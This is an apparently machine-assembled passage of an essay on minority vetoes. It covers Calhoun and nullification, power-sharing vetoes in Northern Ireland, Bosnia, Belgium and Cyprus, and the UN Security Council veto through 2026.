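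The protest claimed that a single state could nullify a federal law, or stop it from operating within the state's borders. The law would stay suspended there unless three quarters of the states overruled the objection. In November 1832 a South Carolina convention declared the tariffs of 1828 and 1832 void in the state from the following February. President Andrew Jackson rejected the claim and asked Congress for authority to use force. Congress granted it in March 1833 and also passed a compromise tariff that would reduce duties in stages until 1842. South Carolina then withdrew its nullification.

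The nullification crisis is better evidence that a determined state could extract concessions than that a recognised veto would lead to peaceful agreement. No other state accepted South Carolina's right to nullify, and Congress passed the new tariff as an ordinary law while both sides prepared for armed conflict. Calhoun's supporters could still say that the threat of a veto had produced the compromise he predicted.

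James Madison, a principal drafter of the Constitution and a former president, opposed nullification. Calhoun's allies cited resolutions that Madison had drafted for Virginia in 1798, but he insisted that these called for the states to act together. In *To Edward Everett* (Madison, 1830), he pointed out that under nullification, 7 of the 24 states could impose their reading of the Constitution on the other 17, since overruling a state's objection would take 18. An import duty also had to apply in every state, because goods could enter through a state that didn't collect it and undercut the duty in the others.

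Madison also considered whether necessity would force the parties to agree. He accepted that it forces branches of one government to agree, because none of them can act alone. But a state and the federal government each had its own legislature, courts and armed force, so either could try to impose its will. This is a serious objection to nullification but a weaker one to the *Disquisition*, where the interests could hold their vetoes within a single government.

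Supporters of nullification replied that a state would use the power only in a clear case. In *Notes on Nullification*, Madison called this presumption "a mockery" and cited South Carolina's own conduct as evidence against it. He accepted that people facing intolerable oppression have a natural right to resist, but denied that a state could suspend federal laws while remaining in the Union. A state that thought a law unconstitutional could seek its repeal, go to court or propose an amendment. Calhoun would answer that these remedies are of little use to a permanent minority, which can lose every vote even when its complaint is just.

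### The people without a veto

In a private letter of 1830, Calhoun wrote that the tariff was the occasion of the conflict but that its real cause was slavery and the economy that had grown up around it. The introduction to Madison's *On the Nullifying Doctrine* notes that many Northerners also linked nullification directly to the survival of slavery. As the free states' population grew, Southern slaveholders feared that a national majority would eventually act against them. Calhoun's last plan for the Union would have given it two presidents, one for each section, and required both to approve every act of Congress.

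Enslaved people had the strongest claim to a veto by Calhoun's own test, but they had neither a veto nor a vote. He wanted to consult every interest that government might affect "unequally and injuriously", and the law injured enslaved people most, by treating them as property. Calhoun avoided the contradiction by extending the vote only to adult male citizens, calling liberty "a reward to be earned", and denying that all people are born free and equal.

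In 1830 enslaved people made up more than half of South Carolina's population. A state veto would have protected the white minority there from a national majority while leaving it free to rule the state's enslaved majority. The argument that vetoes leave few people to exploit also fails, because it assumes that nearly everyone belongs to an interest with a veto, and enslaved people did not.

### Which interests should have a veto?

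Even without the racial exclusion, it is unclear who should have a veto. Calhoun would give one to each interest that government might harm, but those interests change from one decision to the next. A tariff divides manufacturers from farmers, while a banking law may divide creditors from debtors within both groups. Someone has to choose which interests get a veto, and if a majority chooses, it can leave out the people who most need protection.

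Calhoun doubts that anyone can design in advance a constitution that gives every major interest a veto. He observes that most such constitutions have grown out of conflicts in which neither side could defeat the other. This explains how some groups obtain vetoes, but the process favours groups that already have power. Rome's plebeians, for example, could refuse to fight in its wars. A scattered or terrorised minority may be unable to force a settlement, although it needs protection more.

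Each interest also contains its own minorities. Calhoun says individuals can trust the majority of their own interest because they all want the same things from the government. South Carolina is again a counterexample, since many of its white citizens opposed nullification and were outvoted in the state convention. A state veto did not protect them, and giving their faction a veto would have left any minority within it with the same problem.

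Madison made a general argument of this kind in an unsent letter of 1834, which Levine's *James Madison in favor of majority rule* quotes and discusses. Madison wrote that conflicting interests exist in every community, even in corporations whose members seem to have the same aims, so if a majority cannot be trusted where interests conflict, it cannot be trusted anywhere. He also thought that majorities in the separate states had committed worse abuses than majorities in the Union. A defender of Calhoun can reply that some divisions matter more than others, and that a group that loses every important vote has a better claim to a veto than one that loses some and wins others.

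### Does the argument survive without slavery?

Calhoun's basic worry was that a majority can exploit a minority through laws that look fair, and that elections may give the minority no way out. That worry does not depend on slavery. In *Majority Rule versus Consensus*, Read (2009) therefore treats government by consensus as a theory that needs its own critique, and follows his chapters on Calhoun with one on minority vetoes in contemporary divided societies. Calhoun's conclusion that every major interest should have a veto is harder to defend than the worry behind it.

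The main difficulty is that blocking a decision can also hurt people. Suppose enslaved people and slaveholders had each held a veto over new national laws. Enslaved people could have stopped Congress from making slavery harsher, but slaveholders could have stopped it from abolishing slavery. Such a veto protects people from new oppression but leaves existing oppression in place. Southern senators later used the filibuster similarly to block civil rights laws.

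Calhoun also allowed for a veto that would let an interest stop the execution of a law already in force. If enslaved people had held that power, they could have suspended the laws that returned fugitives and enforced their owners' claims. Calhoun treats a say in making laws and a veto on their execution as two ways to achieve the same protection, but they have different reversion points. Blocking a new law leaves the old laws in force, while stopping the execution of an existing law can leave no law in force. A veto on execution would help people whom the old laws oppress, but it would also let a powerful interest suspend laws that protect others.

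One reply is to limit the veto to matters vital to the group that holds it. The political scientist Arend Lijphart did this when he made the mutual veto one of four elements of power-sharing in divided societies, alongside broad coalitions, proportional representation and self-government for each community. He identified the mutual veto with Calhoun's concurrent majority and expected groups to use it sparingly, because their rivals could respond with vetoes of their own. That restraint depends on each group wanting something the others can block, so a group content with the status quo has little to fear from retaliation.

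Read's publisher places Lani Guinier's *The Tyranny of the Majority* (1994) in the same tradition. Guinier, an American legal scholar, wanted to protect Black voters and representatives whom white majorities repeatedly outvoted. One of her proposals was cumulative voting, which gives each voter several votes and lets the voter put them all on one candidate. In some cases she also favoured rules that would let a minority block legislation. She proposed such measures as remedies where a majority had persistently shut a minority out. Her answer to who should have a veto is clearer than Calhoun's because it depends on evidence of exclusion, not on a group's size or wealth.

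## Mutual vetoes in four divided societies

Guinier wanted a minority veto as a remedy for proven exclusion, but Lijphart would build one into the constitution from the start. He used the term "consociational democracy" for a system that combines the mutual veto with three other elements of power-sharing. Those three elements give each community a share of power, and the veto protects it as a last resort if they fail.

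*The Use and Abuse of Veto Rights in Power-Sharing Systems* (Allison McCulloch, 2017) quotes two reasons, besides the fear of retaliation, why Lijphart expected communities to use the veto sparingly. Having a veto makes a community feel secure, so it has less need to use it. Each community can also see that constant vetoes would bring government to a halt. Mutual vetoes are relatively rare, according to *Mutual veto and power-sharing* (Ram and Strøm, 2014), but Northern Ireland, Bosnia, Belgium and Cyprus have all tried one.

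### Northern Ireland

The Good Friday Agreement of 1998 followed 30 years of conflict that killed more than 3,500 people. It set up an Assembly in which unionists, who want to stay in the United Kingdom, share power with nationalists, who want a united Ireland. Each member registers as unionist, nationalist or other. Most proposals need only a simple majority, but 30 members can sign a petition of concern, which forces a cross-community vote. The proposal then needs either a majority overall and among both unionists and nationalists, or 60 per cent of all votes and 40 per cent in each of the two groups.

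After the 2022 election the Assembly had 37 unionists, 35 nationalists and 18 others. Suppose all the nationalists, all the others and 14 unionists vote for a bill. It has 67 of the 90 votes, but a petition would defeat it because only 38 per cent of the unionists support it, one vote short of the share required.

McCulloch counts seven petitions of concern between 1998 and 2003, 33 between 2007 and 2011, and 118 between 2011 and 2016. The Detail's *Stormont's petition of concern used 115 times in five years* counts 115 in the last period and mentions three more that fell short of 30 signatures, which probably explains the difference. A speaker in Parallel Parliament's *Northern Ireland (Ministers, Elections and Petitions of Concern) Bill (First sitting) Debate* (2021) said that unionist parties tabled 86 of the 115 and the two main nationalist parties, Sinn Féin and the SDLP, tabled 29.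 The petitions affected 14 of about 70 bills.

These totals overstate the number of disputes, because a petition can target a single amendment. The 118 petitions concerned 33 topics, and 48 of the petitions concerned one welfare bill. The Democratic Unionist Party (DUP) tabled 46 of those 48 against individual amendments, and Sinn Féin, the SDLP and the Greens tabled the other two.

Still, the increase was real, and the obvious cause was the DUP, which from 2007 had more than 30 seats and was the only party that could trigger the veto alone. It joined only one petition in the Assembly's first term but signed over 70 between 2011 and 2016, most of them without any other party.

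McCulloch also sorted the topics of 2011–16 by what was at stake. About 70 per cent touched on matters that constitutions elsewhere list as vital to a community, such as language, education and symbols. Another 12 per cent concerned equality but had no specifically unionist or nationalist side. The remaining 18 per cent looked partisan, including cases in which the DUP and Sinn Féin each blocked investigations into their own members. The classification required judgement because the parties seldom explained in debate which vital interest they were defending.

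Same-sex marriage was the best-known equality case. The DUP blocked five motions in favour of it in those years. In November 2015 the Assembly supported it for the first time, by 53 votes to 52, but only four unionists voted in favour and the motion fell. One DUP member told McCulloch that traditional marriage was a vital interest for most people in both communities. If so, that was a poor reason to use a veto that exists to stop one community from outvoting the other. The UK Parliament, where the DUP had no veto, legalised same-sex marriage in Northern Ireland in 2019.

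#### Reform and recent use

In 2017 the Assembly shrank from 108 seats to 90 while the petition threshold stayed at 30 signatures, and no party has since been large enough to use the petition alone. Under a UK Act of 2022, the 30 signatures must come from more than one party, and at least 30 members must confirm the petition after a 14-day pause, according to Slugger O'Toole's *Has Northern Ireland’s community veto problem been solved?* (2026). Members can also no longer use the petition against disciplinary motions or motions without legal or procedural effect.

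In January 2026 the DUP and two smaller unionist parties used a petition to defeat a non-binding motion asking for observer status in the European Parliament. agendaNi's *Unionists veto EU observer status motion* calls it the first successful petition since November 2015. The 2022 reform should have ruled the petition out, but the Assembly had not yet written the change into its standing orders.

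In November 2026 the DUP tabled another petition, against a Sinn Féin bill requiring a plan for staffing Irish-language schools. The Ulster Unionist Party also signed it. Slugger O'Toole's *Weekly Bulletin 14/11/26* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor called this a "disgraceful abuse of a mechanism designed to protect minorities". A DUP member replied that the party had used a lawful mechanism. The bill fell after the 14-day pause, according to Tuairisc.ie's *Bille Gaelscolaíochta Shinn Féin caite i dtraipisí i ndiaidh vóta i Stormont*. Requiring a second party to sign prevents one party from acting alone, but it does little when the parties of one community agree.

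#### Bringing down the executive

The largest party of each community also has a much stronger veto. The First Minister and deputy First Minister hold office jointly, so if one resigns, the other loses office too. Sinn Féin withdrew in January 2017, and the executive did not return for three years. The DUP withdrew in February 2022 in protest at trade rules introduced after Brexit, and stayed out for two years. Northern Ireland lacked a full executive for about five of the seven years after Sinn Féin's withdrawal, so the smaller Assembly may not be the only reason for the lack of successful petitions.

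A resignation removes the government, whereas a petition leaves the existing law in force. A party can use a resignation to demand something it could not win by a vote, as the tribunes Licinius and Sextius did when they blocked Rome's elections. In October 2026, two DUP politicians urged their party to use a resignation again to force out First Minister Michelle O'Neill, The Irish Times reported in *Second DUP politician calls for collapse of Stormont to force Michelle O’Neill out* (2026).

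### Bosnia and Herzegovina

The Dayton agreement ended the Bosnian war in 1995 and gave the country its constitution. Bosnia has two largely self-governing entities, the mainly Bosniak and Croat Federation and the mainly Serb Republika Srpska. *The Dayton Concept of Performing Legislative and Other Functions*, by Begić, describes the two houses of the state parliament. The House of Representatives has 28 members from the Federation and 14 from Republika Srpska. The House of Peoples has five Bosniaks, five Croats and five Serbs. Every law needs the approval of both houses.

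Three of a people's five delegates can declare that a bill would destroy their people's vital interest. According to the Parliamentary Assembly of BiH's *Vital national interest*, the bill then needs a majority in each of the three delegations. If another delegation disputes the claim, a joint commission with one member from each people has five days to settle the matter. If it fails, the Constitutional Court decides. Between 1996 and 2013, the court ruled on nine such claims and upheld four, three made by Bosniaks and one by Croats.

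The second veto, entity voting, requires no claim about vital interests. A bill first needs a third of the votes from each entity. If it falls short and talks fail, it can still pass by a simple majority, unless two thirds of either entity's members vote against it. Ten of the 14 members from Republika Srpska can therefore block any bill in the 42-member house.

Members have used this veto far more often. *Mandatno izvješće o monitoringu rada Parlamentarne skupštine BiH* (Centri civilnih inicijativa, 2010) records what happened to bills in one full term.

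| Year | Bills passed | Bills rejected | Of these, rejected by entity voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 40 | 20 | 9 |
| 2008 | 41 | 29 | 13 |
| 2009 | 62 | 46 | 38 |
| 2010, to 1 September | 27 | 35 | 23 |
| Total | 170 | 130 | 83 |

Most of the missing votes came from Republika Srpska. Bahtić-Kunrath (2011), in *Of veto players and entity-voting*, studied the same term and concluded that the veto let members "hijack" parliament for exclusive ethnic interests and discouraged compromise. The threat of retaliation does little to restrain Serb parties. They mostly prefer to keep power in Republika Srpska, so they lose less than the other parties when the state parliament passes little.

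The previous parliament had passed 229 laws under the same rules, so the rules do not explain everything. Members could also agree when they all wanted the result. The European Union required five laws before it would let Bosnians travel without visas. These were pending for 14 months, and parliament passed them in June 2009, when citizens of neighbouring countries were about to gain visa-free travel. This case fits Calhoun's argument that necessity produces compromise well.

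The vital interest veto can also do serious damage when blocking a bill leaves no law in force. In 2013, after a court had struck down the law on personal identification numbers, parents could not get numbers for newborn children. BiH Dayton Project reports that Bosniak delegates blocked a replacement, objecting to its urgent passage. The long delay had already led to large protests in Sarajevo.

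Little has changed since. The Parliamentary Assembly of BiH's *Prikaz zakonodavne aktivnosti Parlamentarne skupštine BiH* lists 12 laws passed and 14 bills rejected for all reasons combined between December 2022 and December 2023. Ministers can also stop bills before they reach parliament. In December 2025, seven ministers voted to discuss laws that Bosnia needs to join the European Union, but three from the main Serb party voted against and the meeting could not go ahead, according to bne IntelliNews' *Bosnia fails to advance laws needed for EU accession* (2025).

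### Belgium

Belgium's Dutch speakers outnumber its French speakers and could outvote them in the federal parliament. The alarm bell procedure lets three quarters of either language group's members in a chamber declare that a bill could gravely damage relations between the communities. Parliament then suspends the bill, and the cabinet has 30 days to give an opinion or suggest changes. The cabinet has equal numbers of French- and Dutch-speaking ministers, apart from the prime minister. The veto is suspensive, because parliament can still pass the bill afterwards and the same group cannot stop it a second time.

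McCulloch counts only two uses of Belgium's alarm bell. In 1985 French speakers objected to a bill about a university in Limburg, and on 29 April 2010 they objected to one splitting the electoral district of Brussels-Halle-Vilvoorde, where French-speaking parties could win votes in the Flemish suburbs of Brussels. The government had already resigned over the same dispute before the second alarm, as Wasaweb's *Belgium Alarm bell sounded* (2010) noted that day, although Herenda, in a thesis, blames the alarm for the government's fall. After the election that followed, the parties took 541 days to form a new government, which eventually got the district split as part of a wider deal.

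The alarm bell is rarely used partly because each community already controls its own schools and cultural policy. Kelleher argued in Adalah's newsletter that this autonomy makes Belgians less dependent on vetoes. Stronger vetoes also protect the matters that the communities don't control themselves. For example, changing the boundary of a language region takes a majority in each language group and two thirds of the votes overall, under the constitutional article that Legislationline reproduces. And because a federal cabinet needs ministers from both communities, either side can usually block a bill well before the alarm bell is needed. Its rare use is therefore weak evidence that Belgians are restrained with vetoes in general.

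### Cyprus

When Cyprus became independent in 1960, its constitution divided power between a Greek Cypriot majority and a Turkish Cypriot minority of about a fifth. The president was Greek Cypriot and the vice-president Turkish Cypriot, and each could veto decisions on foreign affairs, defence and security. Turkish Cypriots had 15 of the 50 seats in the House of Representatives, when a proportional share would have been ten, according to Country Studies' *1960 Constitution*. Most laws needed a simple majority, but taxes, the electoral law and laws on town government needed separate majorities of Greek and Turkish Cypriot members, so eight Turkish Cypriot members could block a tax that the other 42 members supported.

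In 1961 the Turkish members of the Cyprus House of Representatives voted against extending the existing tax law and then against a new income tax bill. The House's *Historical review* states that this left the country without tax legislation for four years. Like the town council's school budget, the old tax law had an end date, so vetoing its extension took away revenue instead of preserving it.

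The two sides agree that the quarrel was not about tax. Antifon's *point 5 of november 30 1963 proposal* (2011) reproduces President Makarios's complaint that Turkish members had blocked the tax bills "for matters unconnected with" them. The Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Constitution* describes those matters. Cyprus's constitution promised Turkish Cypriots separate councils in the main towns and 30 per cent of public service jobs, and the government had delivered neither. Greek Cypriots feared that separate councils would lead to partition.

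A veto could not make the government hire anyone or set up a council. The Turkish members could only block something else the government needed, and taxes were among the few subjects they could block. Greek Cypriots saw this as hold-up, while Turkish Cypriots saw it as the only available way to enforce the settlement.

In November 1963 Makarios proposed 13 constitutional amendments that would have abolished the vice-president's veto and the separate majorities. Fighting broke out in December. Turkish Cypriot members stopped attending the House, which restored the income tax without them in 1964. Turkish Cypriots argued that fear had kept their members away and that laws passed without them were unconstitutional, while Greek Cypriots maintained that the institutions still worked, according to Country Studies' *1964-74 Situation*. The island has been physically divided since Turkey invaded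 in 1974. The constitution still reserves seats for Turkish Cypriots, 24 of 80 since 1985, but these have been empty since 1963, according to Commonwealth Governance's *Constitution of Cyprus*.

### How the designs differ

| Veto | Who can use it | Subjects | Who judges the claim | People in neither group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Ireland: petition of concern | 30 members from at least two parties, if one community then withholds enough votes | Nearly any | Nobody | May sign, but count only in the overall total |
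| Bosnia: vital interest | Three of a people's five delegates | Any | Constitutional Court, if talks fail | Cannot sit in the House of Peoples |
| Bosnia: entity voting | Two thirds of either entity's members | Any | Nobody | Count with their entity |
| Belgium: alarm bell | Three quarters of a language group | Most bills | Cabinet with equal numbers from both groups | German speakers have no group of their own |
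| Cyprus: separate majorities | Most of either community's members | Taxes, elections, town government | Nobody | Had to join one of the two communities |

McCulloch calls a veto "restrictive" if it covers only listed subjects and "permissive" if it covers any. A list prevents a party from blocking a marriage law, but it can also leave out something that matters greatly to a community. For example, a planned road between Derry and Dublin, which looks like ordinary infrastructure, divided unionists and nationalists because it would tie the region more closely to the Republic of Ireland. A list also doesn't stop people from vetoing a measure on a listed subject because of a different dispute, as the Cypriot tax votes show. Similarly, the DUP's leader linked the petition against the Irish-language schools bill to Sinn Féin's "arrogance" in a dispute about a Protestant parade.

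McCulloch also distinguishes "corporate" vetoes, which belong to groups the constitution names, from "liberal" ones, which any large enough group can use. Corporate vetoes assure the named groups of lasting protection but leave everyone else with less. In Bosnia, Jews, Roma and people who reject ethnic labels cannot sit in the House of Peoples, and neither can Serbs from the Federation or Bosniaks from Republika Srpska. The European Court of Human Rights first ruled against the exclusion of minorities in 2009, but Bosnia has not carried out the judgment, which Begić blames on the parliament's blocking rules.

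Northern Ireland combines the two. Any 30 members can sign a petition of concern, but the vote that follows counts unionists and nationalists separately. Alex Schwartz, a legal scholar at the University of Glasgow, has measured how much this reduces the voting power of the Alliance Party, whose members register as "other". He counted the possible coalitions in which each party's votes would be decisive under simple majority voting and under the cross-community rule. By this measure, the rule has reduced Alliance's voting power by about 41 percentage points since the 2016 election, and only the DUP gains from it. The calculation treats all coalitions as equally likely, so it doesn't reflect how parties actually vote.

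### The charge of immobilism

The American political scientist Donald Horowitz has argued that consociational systems tend towards immobilism, meaning that governments cannot act even on serious problems. Minorities demand strong vetoes before they will sign a settlement. When the vetoes later prove too strong, their holders can block any attempt to weaken them.

John McGarry and Brendan O'Leary, prominent defenders of Northern Ireland's settlement, think critics exaggerate the deadlock. With Schwartz and Christopher McCrudden, they compared the Assembly with the Scottish Parliament, which had wider powers, no similar veto and a single-party majority. The Scottish Parliament passed only eight more laws over the same period, as McCulloch reports. This is useful evidence against the claim that petitions paralysed the Assembly. However, a count of laws leaves out bills that ministers never introduced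 because they expected a veto, and the comparison predates the Assembly's collapse in 2017.

McGarry and O'Leary also answer the complaint that a government of nearly all parties has nobody to hold it to account. According to a passage quoted in a Northern Ireland Assembly briefing, each minister faces a committee led by someone from another party. These committees help with scrutiny, but they cannot restore an executive that one party has left.

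Their broader defence is that the realistic alternative to power-sharing may be renewed conflict rather than efficient majority rule. That is plausible for Northern Ireland and Bosnia, where communities might not have signed the peace agreements without a veto. This argument justifies having some veto, but not one as easy to use as entity voting. In Cyprus, peace lasted less than four years despite the vetoes.

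### When do parties abuse a veto?

Joanne McEvoy, whose chapter *We Forbid! The Mutual Veto and Power-Sharing Democracy* (2013) McCulloch builds on, thinks mutual vetoes work better when they cover fewer subjects. McEvoy would have the parties agree on a list of subjects open to veto, including identity, language, education, the budget and security. This would have stopped the petitions on same-sex marriage but allowed the petition against the Irish-language schools bill and the Cypriot tax votes, so the list does not prevent the disputes that cause most anger between communities.

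McCulloch would not limit the subjects a veto can cover, but would make the veto harder to trigger and require its users to explain what harm the proposal would do. Bosnia's experience offers some support for this approach. The vital interest veto, which requires a reason that a court may examine, produced nine court cases in 17 years, while entity voting stopped 83 bills in four years. But Serb members had little need to argue before a court when they could use entity voting to block the same bill without giving a reason, and they brought none of the four successful claims. If Bosnia abolished entity voting, they would probably use the vital interest veto more.

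An explanation also means little if nobody assesses it. Schwartz proposes presuming that a petition about flags, language or national identity is legitimate, but letting opponents overturn it by showing that the proposal would do the petitioners' community no appreciable harm. He suggests that the petition against the Irish-language schools bill might have failed this test, because the claimed harm to unionists looked "strained". He expects some judicial supervision to be necessary, perhaps by a fast-acting panel. McCrudden and his colleagues would prefer the parties to settle such disputes themselves, but that works less well when the party using the veto would have to agree that it was abusing it.

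The evidence most clearly supports Horowitz's claim that these vetoes are hard to reform. According to a later article by McCulloch, Bosnia's parties all want to change the veto rules but cannot agree how, and Serb parties in particular refuse anything that might weaken their protection. Northern Ireland did reform its petition of concern in 2022, but through an Act of the UK Parliament, which no party in the Assembly could veto.

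## The veto in the UN Security Council

No higher body can change the veto in the United Nations Security Council in the way that the UK Parliament changed Northern Ireland's. The Council can impose sanctions, send peacekeepers and authorise war, and its decisions bind all 193 member states. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members with a veto. The General Assembly, where every state has one vote, elects the other ten members for two-year terms.

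### What Article 27 requires

Article 27 of the UN Charter gives each Council member one vote. A procedural decision, such as adopting an agenda, needs any nine of the 15 votes. Every other decision needs nine votes "including the concurring votes of the permanent members".

Read literally, this means an abstention by a permanent member blocks a decision, because a state that abstains has not concurred. Since 1946, however, the Council has treated only a negative vote as a veto, and the International Court of Justice accepted this practice in 1971. A permanent member can therefore let a text pass without endorsing it. Absence doesn't block a decision either. In the summer of 1950, the Council recommended military help for South Korea while the Soviet Union was boycotting its meetings.

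Abstentions still matter because they do not count towards the nine votes a draft needs to pass. A draft that wins eight votes or fewer fails even without a veto, and a permanent member's vote against it does not normally count as one, as the UK government's *Vetoed draft resolutions in the UN Security Council* (2015) explains.

Article 27 also requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on settling the dispute peacefully, but not when it votes on sanctions or force. States have rarely insisted on this rule. On 25 February 2022, Russia vetoed a draft resolution about its own invasion of Ukraine.

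The Charter does not specify who decides whether a matter is procedural. In 1945 the four governments that sponsored the founding conference declared that this preliminary question was also subject to veto. A permanent member could thus use what diplomats call a double veto, first vetoing the claim that a matter was procedural and then vetoing the proposal. The UN's list of vetoes, the Dag Hammarskjöld Library's *Security Council*, records three vetoes on the preliminary question, all Soviet, between 1946 and 1948. When the Soviet Union tried to use a double veto to stop an inquiry in Laos in 1959, the Council's president ruled that the matter was procedural and the inquiry went ahead.

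### The bargain of 1945

The UN's founders had watched the League of Nations fail. The League did not count the votes of the parties to a dispute. In 1933, when its Assembly condemned Japan's conquest of Manchuria, Japan cast the only vote against, which did not count, and then left the League. Germany left the same year, the League expelled the Soviet Union in 1939 for attacking Finland, and the United States had never joined.

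The new organisation was to have much stronger powers, including the authority to order sanctions and use force. No great power would join a body that could turn those powers against it. Smaller states, led by Australia, tried to narrow the veto at the founding conference in San Francisco. The great powers made clear that there would be no Charter without the veto, and the smaller states gave way.

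### The record

Sievers and Daws, in *Veto statistics adjusted to show votes on issues of international peace*, count 318 vetoes publicly cast by permanent members on 264 proposals up to September 2025. Vetoes blocked three more proposals in 2026: Russia and China together vetoed one on the Strait of Hormuz in April and one on Iran in September, and Russia vetoed one on Western Sahara in October. Combining these with the dates in the UN's list gives the following totals.

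| Period | Soviet Union/Russia | United States | United Kingdom | China | France | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1946–1990 | 114 | 69 | 30 | 3 | 18 | 234 |
| 1991–2010 | 6 | 13 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 23 |
| 2011–2026 | 38 | 12 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 66 |
| Total | 158 | 94 | 30 | 23 | 18 | 323 |

The first row combines two different periods. The United States cast no vetoes until March 1970, when it joined Britain in blocking a draft on white-ruled Southern Rhodesia. It then cast 69 by the end of 1990, while the Soviet Union cast only about ten in those two decades. Nobody cast a veto for almost three years after May 1990, during which the Council authorised a war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. France and Britain last used their vetoes in December 1989.

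The Soviet Union cast 51 of its vetoes to block countries from joining the UN, so its early totals make the underlying disputes look larger than they were. It believed that the West was unfairly keeping out socialist states, and it vetoed Italy's membership five times between 1947 and 1952. Without votes on membership, the gap between Russia and the United States up to September 2025 shrinks from 61 vetoes to 17.

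The main subjects of vetoes have changed over time. Britain cast 24 of its 30 vetoes on southern African issues, mostly Southern Rhodesia, Namibia and sanctions against apartheid South Africa. Between 2000 and September 2025, vetoes defeated 61 proposals, including 20 on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, 18 on the Syrian war and six on Ukraine. The United States cast most of the vetoes on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. Russia vetoed all 18 proposals on Syria, and China joined it on ten.

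### Western Sahara: when a mandate runs out

In Western Sahara, a former Spanish colony that Morocco mostly controls, a veto helped to end a peacekeeping mission that Russia wanted to keep. The mission, MINURSO, had since 1991 monitored a ceasefire between Morocco and the Polisario Front, which wants independence for the territory's Sahrawi people. It was also supposed to help organise a referendum, which never took place because the sides disagreed about who could vote. The Council authorised the mission for a limited period each time, and in October 2025 renewed it until 31 October 2026 (United Nations, 2025).

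The day before the mandate of the peacekeeping mission in Western Sahara ran out, the Council voted on rival American and Russian drafts (Lederer, 2026, *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated*). The American draft would have closed the mission in April 2027, replaced it with a political one, and called autonomy under Moroccan sovereignty "the only feasible solution". It won 11 votes, two more than it needed, but Russia vetoed it.

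Russia's draft would have extended the existing mission for a year. Three members voted for it, the United States voted against and 11 abstained. The American vote was not a veto, because the draft was six votes short of the nine it needed. allAfrica's *Western Sahara* (2026) and Al Mouahidi's *Morocco Closes Minurso Chapter After Russian Veto* (2026) both called it one. The mandate expired the next day, after 35 years.

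The votes suggest that Russia most wanted renewal and the United States most wanted its own draft, but each preferred expiry to the other's proposal, so neither proposal could pass. A veto could not extend MINURSO's mandate past its end date. If the mission had had no end date, the same votes would have left it in place. The UN observer missions in the Middle East and Kashmir, both from the 1940s, have open-ended mandates, so a permanent member that wants to keep them can veto any resolution to end them.

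The reversion point suited Morocco, which holds most of the territory whether or not UN observers are there. Al Mouahidi reports that Morocco's foreign minister, Nasser Bourita, said the country had known for days that Russia would veto the American text and had chosen not to renegotiate. The royal palace welcomed the result as a step towards removing the subject from the UN. Polisario thanked Russia because the veto stopped the Council from endorsing Moroccan sovereignty. The veto preserved Polisario's legal position, but it also meant that the UN observers had to leave.

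The observers' contribution is disputed. Bourita argued that Polisario had stopped recognising the ceasefire in 2020 and that only 43 of the mission's 157 military personnel worked east of Morocco's defensive wall. Gaston (2026), in *Beyond the Veto*, replies that monitoring and contacts with both sides became more important after the ceasefire broke down, and warns that ending them suddenly leaves a gap.

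### Iran: sanctions without a panel

Six weeks earlier, Russia and China had used the same kind of deadline to end a panel of experts that monitored sanctions on Iran. Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026) reports that the panel's mandate was due to expire on 26 September. The United States proposed extending it for a year. The draft won 11 votes, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining, but Russia and China vetoed it. Lederer (2026), in *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts*, points out that the sanctions stayed in force because they had no expiry date.

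The sanctions had returned in September 2025 through a procedure called snapback, under which a veto could restore sanctions rather than block them. The Council had lifted them as part of the 2015 nuclear deal. If a party to the deal complained of serious violations, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council adopted a resolution to keep them lifted, which any permanent member could veto. Russia and China therefore could not use their vetoes to protect Iran when France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered the procedure.

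Russia said that the resolution behind the deal had expired in October 2025, so neither the panel nor even the meeting had a legal basis. France replied that snapback had lawfully restored the older sanctions and their panel. The United States accused Russia and China of silencing experts whose reports implicated them. Whichever side is right on the law, states must still enforce the sanctions without the panel's reports on who is breaking them.

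When a mandate has an expiry date, a veto holder can also narrow it by threatening to let it expire. In 2014 the Council let UN aid enter Syria through four border crossings without the government's permission. Russia and China vetoed three draft resolutions to renew this authorization between December 2019 and July 2020. By the end of those negotiations only one crossing remained, which members who wanted more accepted because the alternative was to have none.

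### Vetoes that nobody casts in the Council

A list of vetoes leaves out drafts that their sponsors weakened, withdrew or never wrote. The renewal of MINURSO in 2025 is a likely example. No te olvides del Sahara Occidental's *UN Security Council* (2025) reported that the first American draft dropped the Sahrawis' right to self-determination and that the final text restored it under Russian pressure. The same site's *Russia reveals* reported that Russia would have vetoed the text if it had not been changed. Russia and China abstained, and the resolution passed. The United States seems to have conceded just enough to avoid a veto, as with the tax rate just under 16 in Miller's model.

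The site, which campaigns for the Sahrawi cause, also credits Russia with keeping Morocco's plan from getting priority. That seems to overstate Russia's success, because the text, as Security Council Report's *Western Sahara* (2025) quotes it, called for negotiations "taking as basis Morocco's Autonomy Proposal". Russia won a reference to self-determination but not equal treatment for independence.

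Researchers can compare successive drafts, interview diplomats and study what governments say after a vote. These methods can show that a text changed, but it is harder to show that a veto threat changed it, because sponsors also soften drafts to reach the nine votes needed to pass. In March 2003, for example, the United States, Britain and Spain withdrew a draft that would have cleared the way for war in Iraq. France had threatened to veto it, but the sponsors had probably not secured nine votes either. The threat did not prevent the war, which began within days.

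Sponsors also sometimes call a vote on a draft they expect to fail, to make an opponent block it publicly, as legislatures do to embarrass a president. Sievers and Daws attribute the rise in divisive votes since 2000 partly to members becoming less willing to hide their disagreements. The low number of vetoes in 1991–2010 may reflect real agreement, or just more drafts that nobody put to a vote.

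Members can also block business to which the veto does not formally apply. The Council chooses the chairs of its sanctions committees by consensus, so any member can hold up the list of chairs. Massoud (2026) reported in *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* that in August 2026 the Council still had no agreed list for that year.

### Does the veto prevent war or protect the guilty?

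Defenders say that the veto keeps the great powers in the UN and stops the UN from going to war with one of them. In October 2026, Russia's deputy envoy, Anna Evstigneeva, called the veto a guarantee against new global threats and denied that it is a defect, according to РАПСИ's *Вето в СБ выступает механизмом учета позиций сторон* (2026). The history of the League of Nations supports the claim that the veto keeps the great powers in, and no permanent member has ever left the UN.

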